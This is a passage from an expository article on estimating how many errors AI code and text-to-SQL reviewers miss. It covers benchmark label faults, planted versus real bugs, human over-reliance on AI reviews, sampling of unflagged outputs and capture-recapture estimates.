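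SQLFixAgent misses only 199 errors, but 633 queries are wrong after its repairs. It flagged the other 434 and either failed to fix them or changed them from correct to wrong.

About 55% of the queries that ErrorLLM flagged are wrong after repair (357 of 644), compared with 18% of those it did not flag. Users would therefore benefit from knowing which queries a system has repaired.

The best case assumes a perfect reviewer, who would have to check 644 queries for ErrorLLM. If the reviewer recognized a hypothetical 80% of the flagged errors, another 103 would remain, for a total of 264. Developers also often take no action on a flag. At the company in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), they marked 26.2% of an automated reviewer's comments "Won't Fix" or "Closed". Some of those comments were mistaken, so this figure doesn't show how many real errors the developers left in place.

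### When the generator improves

A better generator makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to detect. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. The judges' recall fell substantially as the generators became stronger. Problem difficulty had no consistent effect on recall, although judges rejected more correct answers to hard problems. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which covers advanced mathematics, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors more easily in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three.

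The evidence for code is less direct. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) concludes that low-level bugs become rarer as models improve, while logical and semantic errors become more prominent. Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's reviewer caught a larger share of known bugs in human-written code than in code from Codex. This could be because Codex makes subtler mistakes, or because the reviewer and Codex use the same underlying model and miss the same errors.

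Lower recall doesn't necessarily mean more misses. The table uses invented figures, with a false-alarm rate of 5% throughout.

| | Older generator | Newer generator | Newer generator, four times the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Share wrong | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Recall | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Misses | 120 | 60 | 240 |
| Residual error rate | 15.3% | 6.6% | 6.6% |

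With the newer generator, the detector's recall falls from 60% to 40%, but the number of errors it misses halves. This is because the share of wrong outputs drops to a third, while the share of errors that the detector misses rises only by half, from 40% to 60%. Even without a detector, the newer generator would leave 100 errors, fewer than the older one leaves with one.

A detector can miss more errors even when there are fewer to find, if the share it misses rises enough. This happened with Shen and colleagues' rules on BIRD when GPT-4o replaced GPT-3.5. The number of wrong queries fell by 27%, but the share of them that the rules missed rose by 44%, so the rules missed slightly more wrong queries overall.

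### When there is more code

The last column of the invented table shows the effect of volume. If the rates stay constant, four times as much output produces four times as many misses. At that volume, the newer generator leaves twice as many misses as the older one did, even though each of its outputs is much more likely to be correct.

By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. If one in twenty contained a serious bug and the reviewer found 70% of them (both figures are invented), it would miss about 1,500 serious bugs a day.

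Automated review may increase the number of pull requests. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied open-source projects that adopted GitHub Copilot's AI reviewer. Pull requests from people rose by about 8% and those from bots by about 5%. The increase from people came mostly in the first month, and they later opened fewer pull requests than people in comparable projects. Bots' pull requests kept increasing in number and also became larger.

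Larger pull requests can also lower recall. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the odds that a model found a bug fell by about 41% for each standard deviation increase in the log of the change's size.

### How serious are the missed errors?

A misspelled label and a security hole each add one to a count of misses. To estimate the harm from missed errors, a team can apply the first formula to each severity level, multiply each result by the harm of one miss at that level, and add the products. This requires a recall figure for each level, which few studies report.

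The available figures suggest that stronger models find serious defects more often than less serious ones. In Pereira and colleagues' benchmark, with self-criticism and revision, GPT-5.2 found 45.8% of high-severity defects and 27.0% of medium-severity ones, while GPT-5-mini found 48.8% and 26.0%. Two smaller open models, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B, showed no clear difference. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, assigned the severity labels, so some may be wrong.

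Yang and colleagues found that the odds of detection were 1.9 times as high for severe bugs as for less severe ones, after adjusting for the size of the change and other factors. If a model found 60% of less severe bugs, it would find about 74% of severe ones. Visibility mattered more, as the odds were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the changed lines. A model can therefore still easily miss a severe bug that depends on code elsewhere in the project.

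The difference was smaller for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, where it found 66.1% of critical defects and 56.1% of minor ones. After examining a sample of cases, Zheng and colleagues suggest that serious defects leave clearer signs in the code and in reviewers' discussions.

Missed severe defects can account for most of the harm even when a detector has higher recall for severe defects than for medium ones. Suppose a set of pull requests contains 100 medium defects and 20 severe ones. A reviewer with GPT-5.2's recall would miss 73 medium defects and about 11 severe ones. If each missed medium defect costs $560 and each missed severe one costs $60,000, the amounts used earlier for an ordinary bug and a security hole, the severe misses would account for about 94% of the total cost.

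The result depends heavily on the weights. When *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) scores code reviewers, it counts a critical finding as four medium ones. At that ratio, the 11 severe misses would count for 44 points and the medium misses for 73, so the medium defects would seem the larger problem.

### Do people check less after a clean result?

The formulas count the errors the detector leaves, but a person may still find some of them. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance on a clean review a serious risk but do not measure it. A developer surveyed for *Automated Code Review In Practice* was similarly concerned that reviewers may assume the bot would have mentioned any other problem.

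If someone fixes every flagged error and a reviewer finds a share h of the unflagged ones, the share of all errors that remains is:

(1 − r) × (1 − h)

Over-reliance on a detector is most dangerous when its recall is low. Suppose a reviewer working alone finds half of all errors, and a team adds a detector with a recall of 30%. If the reviewer still finds half of the unflagged errors, 35% of all errors remain. If the reviewer relies on the detector and finds only 20% of them, 56% remain, which is worse than having no detector. In this example, the detector helps only if the reviewer finds at least 29% of the errors it missed. With ErrorLLM's recall of 76%, only 24% of errors would remain even if the reviewer found none of the unflagged ones.

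Estimates of how well people and models work together often leave this effect out. Yang and colleagues calculate that human reviewers and Claude Opus 5 would together catch 82.1% of the bugs in their benchmark. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the code was merged, and the model found 64.2% of the other half. The calculation assumes that people would still have caught their half if they had seen the model's review.

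An experiment with 29 developers casts doubt on that assumption. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in 12 small programs. Developers reviewed some programs alone and others with a review that ChatGPT (GPT-4) had written beforehand. ChatGPT's reviews listed 42% of the planted problems on average. The final reviews by developers who started from them covered a median of 50%, the same as for developers working alone. They would have covered about 71% if the developers had also found half of the problems ChatGPT missed.

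These figures imply that developers found about one in seven of the problems that ChatGPT missed, but the estimate is rough because it combines an average with a median. Those problems may have been harder to find, but the developers' comments also suggest that ChatGPT's reviews narrowed their search. Across 24 reviews in each group, developers working alone commented on 484 different lines. Those who started from ChatGPT's review commented on 371, kept mostly to the lines it had already mentioned, and did not save time.

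The developers in this experiment saw a list of problems, so it did not test how people respond to a false "all clear". Medical research has tested this directly. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists to decide which of 90 chest X-rays required a follow-up scan. The radiologists read the images once without AI and three times with results that they believed came from AI. The researchers had chosen these results and labelled four cancers "normal". Without AI, the radiologists missed these four cancers in 2.7% of readings. With the false result, they missed them in 20.7% to 33.0% of readings, depending on how the researchers presented it.

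The increase was large, but the analysis covered only five radiologists and four such cases, or 20 readings per condition. Bernstein and colleagues also cite an earlier mammography study with a similar result. When a computer aid failed to mark a cancer, 21% of readers using the aid recognized the cancer, compared with 46% of readers without the aid.

People can accept many of a detector's misses and still perform better with it overall. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers accepted 70% of the AI's false negatives. But AI assistance still raised their AUC, which measures how well they separated normal from abnormal findings, from 68.9% to 90.0%.

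Reviewers of generated code may also become less careful with experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI coding agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of these pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while the number of line-specific comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period. The study did not measure the quality of the agents' code, so better code may explain the rise in approvals.

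Often no human checks the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in its GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing for the rest. If a project merges code that only a detector has checked, h is zero and every error the detector missed stays in the code.

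## How is recall measured when the errors are known?

To calculate recall, researchers need to know which outputs in a set are wrong. They can compare every output with a gold answer, ask experts to label the outputs, plant errors in correct code, or reuse errors found earlier. Faulty gold answers usually make measured recall too low. Errors found earlier usually make it too high, because they tend to be easier to find than the rest. Planted errors often inflate it too, although researchers can choose ones that are hard to find.

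### Comparing outputs with a gold answer

Most text-to-SQL studies label a generated query wrong if its result differs from the gold query's result. For other code, researchers usually run tests or, as Erfanian and colleagues did for invented library features, check that the code fails in the expected way. These methods make it easy to label every output, so researchers can compute recall, precision and the false-alarm rate from one set of outputs.

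Some of these labels are wrong, because an incorrect query can match the gold result by chance, and a correct query can fail to match it when the gold query is faulty.

### Wrong queries that match the gold result

*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) used formal verification, which relies on logic instead of a fixed set of test data, to look for chance matches. The tool builds a logical formula that describes a small database, with at most five rows per table, and is true only if two queries return different results. A solver then searches for values that make the formula true. If it finds some, the tool runs both queries on a database with those values to confirm the difference.

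One BIRD question asks for the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The gold query and a generated query both return 28 August 1989, but the tool found another database on which their results differ. The gold query contains the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. Its author meant to exclude two normal values, "-" and "+-", but SQL treats the part after OR as a separate condition that is always false. The gold query therefore excludes only "-", while the generated query correctly excludes both.

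The researchers applied the tool to ten text-to-SQL systems on 1,533 BIRD questions. The best system's accuracy was 71.32% under the usual comparison, but fell to 57.82% when a query also had to match the gold query on the databases the tool had found. The difference is 207 queries, most of which were probably not wrong. In a random sample of 50 such queries, the generated query was at fault in 26% and the question was ambiguous in 10%. In most of the others, the gold query was faulty. At that rate, about 54 of the 207 queries would be real errors that had matched the gold query by chance, with a 95% interval of roughly 30 to 83.

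*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) reports almost the same share. It examines 521 answers that matched the gold result on the benchmark's own database but not on a stricter set of test databases. An audit using AI labels classed 26.1% of them as semantic errors and attributed 37.4% to underspecified questions, 20.5% to suspected faults in the gold query and 15.9% to faults in the artificial test data. A stricter comparison therefore finds hidden errors, but it also marks many reasonable queries as wrong.

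Klopfenstein and colleagues' formal checker cannot find a difference that appears only when a table has more than five rows. It could handle 94% to 97% of the BIRD queries that had passed the usual comparison, but only 51% to 61% on the harder Spider 2.0 benchmark. *Bound to be Complete* (2026) presents a newer checker and tests it on 997 pairs of queries derived from Spider. This checker either produces a database on which two queries differ or shows that they are equivalent.

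When a wrong query returns the right result by chance, it is left out of the errors used to calculate recall. If a detector flags the query, the flag counts as a false alarm, and if it doesn't, the miss isn't counted. Leaving these errors out probably makes measured recall too high, because they are probably harder to find than other errors when the result gives no sign that anything is wrong. If they were equally easy to find, measured recall would stay the same.

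### Faulty gold queries

In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited two benchmarks with the help of SAR-Agent, a system built on OpenAI's o3 model. For each gold query, the agent runs test queries on the database and reports any suspected faults. SQL experts checked every fault the agent reported, then looked for similar ones in other examples.

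They found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) from BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD's development set, and in 76 of 121 (62.8%) from Spider 2.0-Snow. One question asked about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the gold query also counted kindergarten. Other gold queries included boundary values that the question excluded. The totals also include ambiguous questions, which affected 78 of the 263 BIRD examples.

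To measure how errors in the examples affect scores, the researchers took 100 random BIRD examples, corrected the 48 that had errors and reran 16 text-to-SQL systems. On average, 16.4 of a system's outputs changed from wrong to correct and 8.0 from correct to wrong. Some changed because the researchers had reworded the question, so the system wrote a different query. The accuracy of one system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81%, so the apparent number of errors for a detector to find fell by half.

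The number of faults found depends on who looks for them. An earlier audit by SQL experts at Arcwise found errors in 161 of the same 498 examples, or 32.3%. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to search BIRD's whole development set and confirmed errors in only 6.9% of the gold queries. Each audit is itself an error detector that can miss errors, so a cleaned benchmark may still contain faulty labels.

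### How wrong labels distort recall

If a correct query has the label "wrong", a good detector will leave it unflagged, and the researchers will count this as a miss. Let m be the share of outputs labelled wrong that are actually correct. If the detector treats them like any other correct output, then:

measured recall = (1 − m) × true recall + m × false-alarm rate

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 queries are wrong, and a detector has a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Faulty gold queries then cause 100 correct queries to be labelled wrong, and chance matches cause 30 wrong queries to be labelled correct. (All these figures are invented.)

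| | With true labels | With faulty labels |
|---|---|---|
| Queries labelled wrong | 300 | 370 |
| Of these, flagged | 180 | 167 |
| Recall | 60.0% | 45.1% |
| False-alarm rate | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| Precision | 83.7% | 77.7% |

The detector raises the same 215 flags in both columns, but it seems worse on every score in the second.

Faulty labels distort measured recall most for very good detectors, which have few real misses. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 language models to review a correct and a buggy version of each of 120 hardware designs written in Verilog. A simulation supplied the labels. Mahmud then found that six of the "buggy" versions had no logical error. They had failed only because of details of the simulation, such as a built-in delay that made the output lag behind the test's clock. These six designs caused 59 of the 118 apparent misses, and excluding them lowered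 the models' average miss rate from 8.2% to 4.3%.

Alrashed and colleagues found a large effect in text-to-SQL. One of their verifiers, which runs each query on a small invented database, rejected 1,067 gold queries from the Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA benchmarks. The researchers checked 90 of these by hand and judged 63 to be faulty, including some whose questions were ambiguous. One question asked about land burned in North Carolina (NC), but the gold query searched for "NY".

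The sample contained 15 rejected gold queries from each of six groups, divided by benchmark and by whether the verifier had also rejected the generated query for the same question. The gold query was faulty in 43 of the 45 cases where the verifier had accepted the generated query, but in only 20 of the 45 where it had rejected both. Cases where it rejected both were twice as common among the 1,067 queries, so the estimate for the whole set is about 674 faulty queries, or 63%, which is lower than the 70% found in the sample. The 99% interval is wide, from 359 to 910. The estimate leaves out any faulty gold queries that the verifier accepted.

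Alrashed and colleagues used these results to correct the verifier's scores:

| | As measured | Corrected estimate | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 16.9% | 4.2% | 1.8% to 8.6% |
| Recall | 40.5% | 58.8% | 50.2% to 67.5% |

The verifier still misses about four in ten errors, but it looked much worse under the original labels. By the formula above, the change in recall would mean that about a third of the queries labelled wrong were correct. The correction is approximate, partly because a generated query can be wrong even when the gold query is also wrong.

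### Labels from experts

NL2SQL-BUGs, Liu and colleagues' benchmark, relies more on experts. Of its 2,018 queries, 1,019 are correct and 999 are wrong. Two PhD students first checked gold queries from BIRD's development set and removed those they agreed were faulty. The researchers then labelled queries from several text-to-SQL systems by comparing their results with those of the remaining gold queries. The students sorted the errors into 31 subtypes, such as a missing table or the wrong sort order, and a third expert helped settle disagreements.

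The labels "correct" and "wrong" therefore still come from comparing results, but the gold queries are cleaner. Results can still match by chance, and both students may have overlooked some faults.

Six language models judged the queries, with an average accuracy of 75.16%. The table treats wrong queries as the positive class.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.6% | 85.3% | 31.5% |
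| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 82.3% | 39.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.8% | 86.2% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.7% | 67.3% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.4% | 85.4% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.3% | 86.7% | 37.7% |

Only Gemini 2.0 Flash had higher precision than recall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 86% of the errors here, but no more than 43% when Gong and colleagues asked it for a yes/no verdict on its own queries. The generators were different, and the prompts probably were too. A judge's recall can therefore be very different with another prompt or another set of errors.

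Liu and colleagues also report how often each model named the right type of error. GPT-4o did so for 67% of queries that left out a condition stated in the question, but for none of those with the wrong type of join. A model can correctly flag a query and still name the wrong type of error, so these figures don't measure recall by error type.

Experts often disagree about whether a query is correct. In *SALUS* (2026), two PhD students independently judged the gold queries for 298 BIRD tasks and disagreed on about 41 of them (86.24% agreement). After discussion, they recorded 166 errors, 134 of which were incorrect SQL.

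Measured recall will be too high if experts overlook the same subtle errors as the detector, because nobody counts those misses. It will be too low if the experts label a reasonable reading of an ambiguous question as an error.

### Planted errors

Researchers who plant an error know where it is. An early example for code written by language models is *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The researchers paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in code from ChatGPT and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. They used this code to train and test CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of code. CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without AI help.

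The contractors had to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this rule. Choosing bugs this way makes recall lower than it would be on randomly planted bugs, especially for the critic used to select them.

McAleese and colleagues also tested critics on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. People found the planted bugs harder to spot than these natural ones. But the natural bugs came from answers in which a human rater had already noticed a clear problem, so the comparison left out the natural bugs that people overlook.

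Mahmud's comparison is fairer because it uses 42 hardware designs that each have both a real bug written by a language model and a planted bug that changes a single operator or value. The 12 models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%), and ten of the models missed more real bugs than planted ones. The models rejected the correct versions about equally often in both tests, so a greater overall tendency to reject code doesn't explain the difference. Each total counts the same 42 bugs once per model, so the evidence is weaker than it would be with 504 different bugs.

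Crupi and colleagues' results, described earlier, point the same way: GPT-4-turbo caught planted bugs more often than mistakes that models had made themselves.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* reports a much larger gap. Its best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 score of 84.7% on planted bugs and 6.6% on real pull requests. Most of this gap may come from other differences between the two tests. The typical planted example was 5 lines long, and the typical real one was 117. The researchers also treated every line changed by a bug fix as a bug location, although some changes may have been unrelated tidying. The same model had an F1 score of 36.4% on another benchmark of 50 real pull requests, where people had selected the issues to find.

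Planted errors are easier to detect when a program makes them through small random changes, but they can be hard to detect when people choose them to fool a detector. Planting can also distort the false-alarm rate, because a detector that finds a bug already present in the original code will seem to have raised a false alarm.

### Flags raised for the wrong reason

A detector can flag a wrong output without finding the error. This happens most with judges that reject many outputs. GPT-4.1 rejected 58.8% of the correct designs in Mahmud's benchmark, so we would expect it to reject many buggy ones even if it detected none of the bugs. Both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 flagged a design with a faulty reset, but they identified valid code as the error and did not mention the reset.

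Mahmud checked the reasons given for all 1,309 correct flags. Two language models classified each explanation, a third settled disagreements, and a person reviewed those labelled false. Overall, 94% of the explanations identified the real defect. The share was much lower for Llama 3.3 70B, which flagged 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained the bug in only 41%. The 74% is the relevant recall for a system that only withholds flagged code, but the 41% is more informative when a developer has to fix the bug.

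### Replaying errors found earlier

In a replay test, researchers run a detector on old code and count how many known errors it finds. Trębacz and colleagues tested OpenAI's code reviewer this way, using issues that an earlier review model had raised and people had confirmed. They varied how much computation the new reviewer could use, and it found a large share of the serious issues even with a small amount.

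Such a test contains only errors that an earlier reviewer found. A newer reviewer of the same kind will probably find most of them too, but the test leaves out any errors that both miss. Suppose some code contains 100 errors, of which the earlier reviewer found 60. If the newer one finds 54 of those 60 but only 6 of the other 40, its measured recall is 90%, while its true recall is 60%.

Results from Yang and colleagues' benchmark of confirmed bugs suggest that this bias is real. Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of all the bugs but only 64.2% of the half that human reviewers had missed, so it must have found about 80% of the half they had caught. A replay test based on the human reviews would have given the 80% figure.

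Trębacz and colleagues note that their test also cannot show whether a new finding is correct unless a person checks it. In the SAR-Agent audit, such checks made a large difference to measured precision. The agent flagged 274 examples, including 138 of the 161 errors on Arcwise's earlier list, so its recall in a replay test would be 85.7%. If only errors on the list counted, its precision would be 50%. When Jin, Zhu and colleagues checked the other flags, they confirmed another 90 errors, which raised precision to 83%.

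### What to report with a recall figure

Researchers who report recall should say which generator made the errors, or who planted or found them. They should also say how they labelled the outputs, whether they checked the gold answers, and whether a flag had to identify the actual error to count as a detection.

Overall recall depends on the mix of error types in the test set. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Claude Haiku 4.5 found 69.6% of security problems, 24.5% of logic errors and none of the performance problems. Its overall recall was 29.3%, and it would have been higher on a test set with a larger share of security problems. When recall is reported for each type, readers can estimate overall recall for their own mix of errors.

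Readers also need to know how common errors are to interpret the precision reported with recall. About half of the queries in NL2SQL-BUGs are wrong, and GPT-4o's precision there was 73%. If only 18% of queries were wrong, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of 37%.

Finally, recall should be reported with a confidence interval based on the number of wrong outputs, not the size of the whole test set. If a detector finds 80% of the errors, the exact 95% interval is 56% to 94% with 20 errors, 71% to 87% with 100, and 77% to 82% with 1,000. In Mahmud's benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash found all 114 bugs and Claude Haiku 5.5 found 110. Their intervals overlap (about 97% to 100% and 91% to 99%), so the test doesn't clearly show which has higher recall.

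Such an interval accounts for chance in which errors ended up in the test, but not for wrong labels. More queries from the same faulty benchmarks would have narrowed the interval around the 40.5% recall that Alrashed and colleagues measured for the verifier, but their best estimate of its true recall is 58.8%.

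## How are missed errors estimated when nobody knows where they are?

Outside a benchmark, an output usually has no gold query to compare it with. People check the outputs that a detector flags and use the rest, so they learn its precision but not its recall. They can estimate the misses in four ways: checking a random sample of unflagged outputs, comparing the errors that two detectors find, correcting a judge's counts with a small set of human labels, or waiting for failures. A random sample requires the fewest assumptions. Comparing detectors or waiting for failures usually gives too low an estimate.

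### Checking only the flagged outputs

*Text-to-SQL Dataset Quality Assessment* (Sabadosh and Kotsovsky, 2026) looked for faulty question-query pairs in all 11,840 examples of the full Spider release. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged every pair, and automatic checks searched for problems such as queries that fail to run. The researchers then reviewed 367 flagged examples by writing their own query for each and comparing its result with the gold query's. They confirmed defects in 263, or 72%.

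The researchers reviewed every example in some groups and only a sample in others, so this 72% is not the precision of the whole audit. The table shows the groups in which both judges gave the same verdict.

| Verdict of both judges | Examples | Selected for review | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 1,132 | 212 | 130 |
| Partially correct | 316 | 30 | 28 |
| Unanswerable | 31 | 31 | 26 |
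| Correct | 7,281 | 0 | unknown |

In the "incorrect" group, 61% of the sampled queries had confirmed defects. Another 59 queries were only partially correct, and counting them as errors would raise precision to 89%.

The audit cannot be used to calculate recall, because the researchers did not review a random sample of the 7,281 examples that both judges called correct. At the 61% rate, the "incorrect" group contains about 690 wrong queries. If 1% of the "correct" group were wrong, the judges would have found roughly 90% of the errors in these two groups. If 10% were wrong, they would have found about 49%.

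The judges missed some errors in a small cross-check. Liu and colleagues had reported 16 faulty examples in Spider's development set, and Sabadosh and Kotsovsky agreed that 11 of them were clearly wrong. Both judges had marked 8 of these 11 as incorrect, a recall of 73% with a 95% interval of 39% to 94%. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to find their examples, so the list may leave out errors that language models tend to overlook.

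The three missed queries all searched for text with the wrong capitalization and returned an empty or missing result. A simple rule that flags abnormal results would have caught them.

### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers have the same problem. Doctors mostly order invasive tests, such as biopsies, for patients with an abnormal result on a simpler test. If researchers judge the simpler test only by the patients who had both tests, they will overestimate its recall, an effect called verification bias.

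*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer.

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But 75% of patients with an abnormal scan had a biopsy, and only 10% of those with a normal scan did. In 1983, Begg and Greenes proposed correcting for this by applying the cancer rate among biopsied patients to everyone with the same scan result. The correction gives the last column of the table and a recall of 67 ÷ 117, or 57%.

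The correction works only if the scan result alone determines a patient's chance of having a biopsy. In software, reviewers may check unflagged code that looks suspicious. They would then find more errors than in a random sample, and the correction would overestimate how many errors were missed. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version of the correction for three screening tests, which could suit a team that uses several detectors.

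The corrected recall also depends heavily on a few cases. If the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found one cancer instead of five, recall would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers found this problem in a real study of a cervical cancer test, in which 122 of the 435 participants had the full examination. The study reported a corrected recall of 100%, but one missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

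Verification bias is common in published research. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review in which 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals had this bias.

### Checking a random sample of unflagged outputs

Suppose a generator writes 10,000 queries. A detector flags 400 of them, and reviewers confirm that 380 are wrong, so its precision is 95%. The reviewers then check a random sample of 500 from the 9,600 unflagged queries and find 25 errors:

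estimated misses = 9,600 × (25 ÷ 500) = 480

estimated recall = 380 ÷ (380 + 480) = 44%

The 95% interval is roughly 330 to 700 misses, which corresponds to a recall of 35% to 54%. This range is wide, but even at its upper end, recall is far below precision.

Reviewers could also draw one sample of 500 from all 10,000 queries. They would expect to find about 43 errors, 19 of them flagged, and the interval for recall would widen to about 30% to 59%. Sampling the unflagged queries separately is better if people are going to check every flag anyway.

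A random sample of unflagged queries can contain no errors even when the detector has missed some. If 1% of the 9,600 unflagged queries were wrong, a sample of 300 would still have a 5% chance of containing no errors (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A clean sample of that size is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 1%, or 96 missed errors. Recall could then be as low as about 80% for a detector that had found 380 errors, or 17% for one that had found only 20.

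Sabadosh and Kotsovsky could have estimated how many errors their Spider audit missed by checking such a sample of 300 examples that both judges called correct. That is fewer than the 367 flagged examples they reviewed.

The estimate also depends on the reviewers' accuracy. In the invented case, 475 of the 500 sampled queries are correct. If the reviewers wrongly marked 2% of those correct queries as errors, they would count about 34 errors instead of 25, and the estimate would rise from 480 misses to about 660. Having a second person check each apparent error is therefore worthwhile when few sampled outputs are wrong.

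### Sampling more where errors are likely

If reviewers know which outputs are more likely to be wrong, they can use stratified sampling to get a more precise estimate from the same number of checks. They group the unflagged outputs by how likely they are to be wrong, check a random sample from each group to estimate how many errors it contains, and add up the results.

In the invented case, the reviewers might expect more errors in queries that use several tables:

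| Unflagged queries | Number | Sampled | Wrong in the sample | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more tables | 1,600 | 200 | 50 (25%) | 400 |
| One or two tables | 8,000 | 300 | 3 (1%) | 80 |
| Total | 9,600 | 500 | 53 | 480 |

The estimate is still 480, but the 95% interval narrows from about 330–700 to about 380–660. The reviewers must calculate each group's misses separately, because applying the overall rate of 53 in 500 to all 9,600 queries would give about 1,020 misses, more than twice the correct estimate.

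They also need to sample every group, including those where they expect few errors. If they checked only the queries with three or more tables, they would count 400 misses and overlook the other 80.

### What legal searches show

Lawyers often have to search a large collection of documents for those relevant to a case. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested an IBM search system on nearly 40,000 documents from a corporate lawsuit. Two lawyers made 51 requests, and paralegals kept revising each search until the lawyer believed it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

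Blair and Maron measured an average precision of 79% across 40 requests, but an average recall of only 20%. The lawyers had seen only the documents that the search returned, most of which were relevant, so they couldn't tell from these how many relevant documents were missing.

For most requests, fewer than 2% of documents were relevant, so a random sample of the whole collection would have needed to be very large. Blair and Maron instead sampled parts of the unretrieved collection that they expected to contain many relevant documents. They didn't count relevant documents elsewhere, so their 20% recall estimate is an upper limit. The lawyers judged the samples without knowing that their own searches had missed these documents. Software teams could similarly hide a detector's verdicts by mixing flagged and unflagged outputs, since reviewers may check code less carefully if they know the detector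 has passed it.

Parties to a lawsuit sometimes run an elusion test. According to the law firm Sidley, the side that supplies the documents reviews a random sample of the "null set", which contains the documents that matched none of the search terms and those that reviewers rejected. Elusion is the share of unretrieved documents that are relevant, which corresponds to the residual error rate of a code detector.

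Recall can be low even when the elusion rate is low. *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* gives an example with 500,000 documents, 5,000 of them relevant. A search returns 2,500 of the relevant documents, so recall is 50%. The other 2,500 are among the 495,000 documents that the search does not return, so elusion is only 0.5%.

A 2023 patent dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL provides an example of an elusion test. According to the court document published by FindLaw, Deal Genius reviewed a sample of 2,397 documents and found two that it should have supplied. If the sample was representative of all 590,706 documents mentioned there, Deal Genius should have supplied about 490 of them, with a 95% interval of roughly 60 to 1,800. To judge whether that is a lot, the parties would also need to know how many relevant documents the search had found.

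Reviewers can also reject relevant documents by mistake. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* therefore recommends sampling from the documents reviewers accepted, those they rejected, and those nobody reviewed. For a code detector, this would mean rechecking some of the flags developers dismissed.

### Comparing two detectors

Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, can also estimate the number of errors in code. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and release them, then make a second catch and see what share of the fish have marks.

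Suppose detector A finds 60 errors, detector B finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. B has found 30 of A's 60 errors, or half. If B also finds half of all errors, there must be 100 in total:

estimated errors = (60 × 50) ÷ 30 = 100

Together the detectors found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different errors, so both missed an estimated 20.

*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) uses Chapman's version of the formula, which is more reliable for small numbers:

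estimated errors = (61 × 51) ÷ 31 − 1 ≈ 99

A standard 95% interval around this estimate runs from about 84 to 115 errors in total, or 4 to 35 that both detectors missed.

False alarms inflate the estimate, so people need to confirm the flags before using the formula. If B also raised 10 false alarms and nobody removed them, the first formula would give (60 × 60) ÷ 30 = 120 errors.

### When detectors share a blind spot

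The calculation assumes that B is equally likely to find an error whether or not A found it. This is often false for language models because they tend to make similar mistakes.

Suppose the code actually contains 200 errors, but both detectors can recognize only the same 100. Of those, A finds 60 and B finds 50, including 30 that both find. These counts are the same as before, so the estimate is still 100 errors, with 20 missed by both detectors. The detectors actually missed 120, so their combined recall is 40% instead of 80%.

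The estimate is also too low if some errors are easier to find than others, because both detectors tend to find the easy ones. It can be too high if the detectors specialize in different errors. If A and B shared only 5 errors instead of 30, the formula would give 600.

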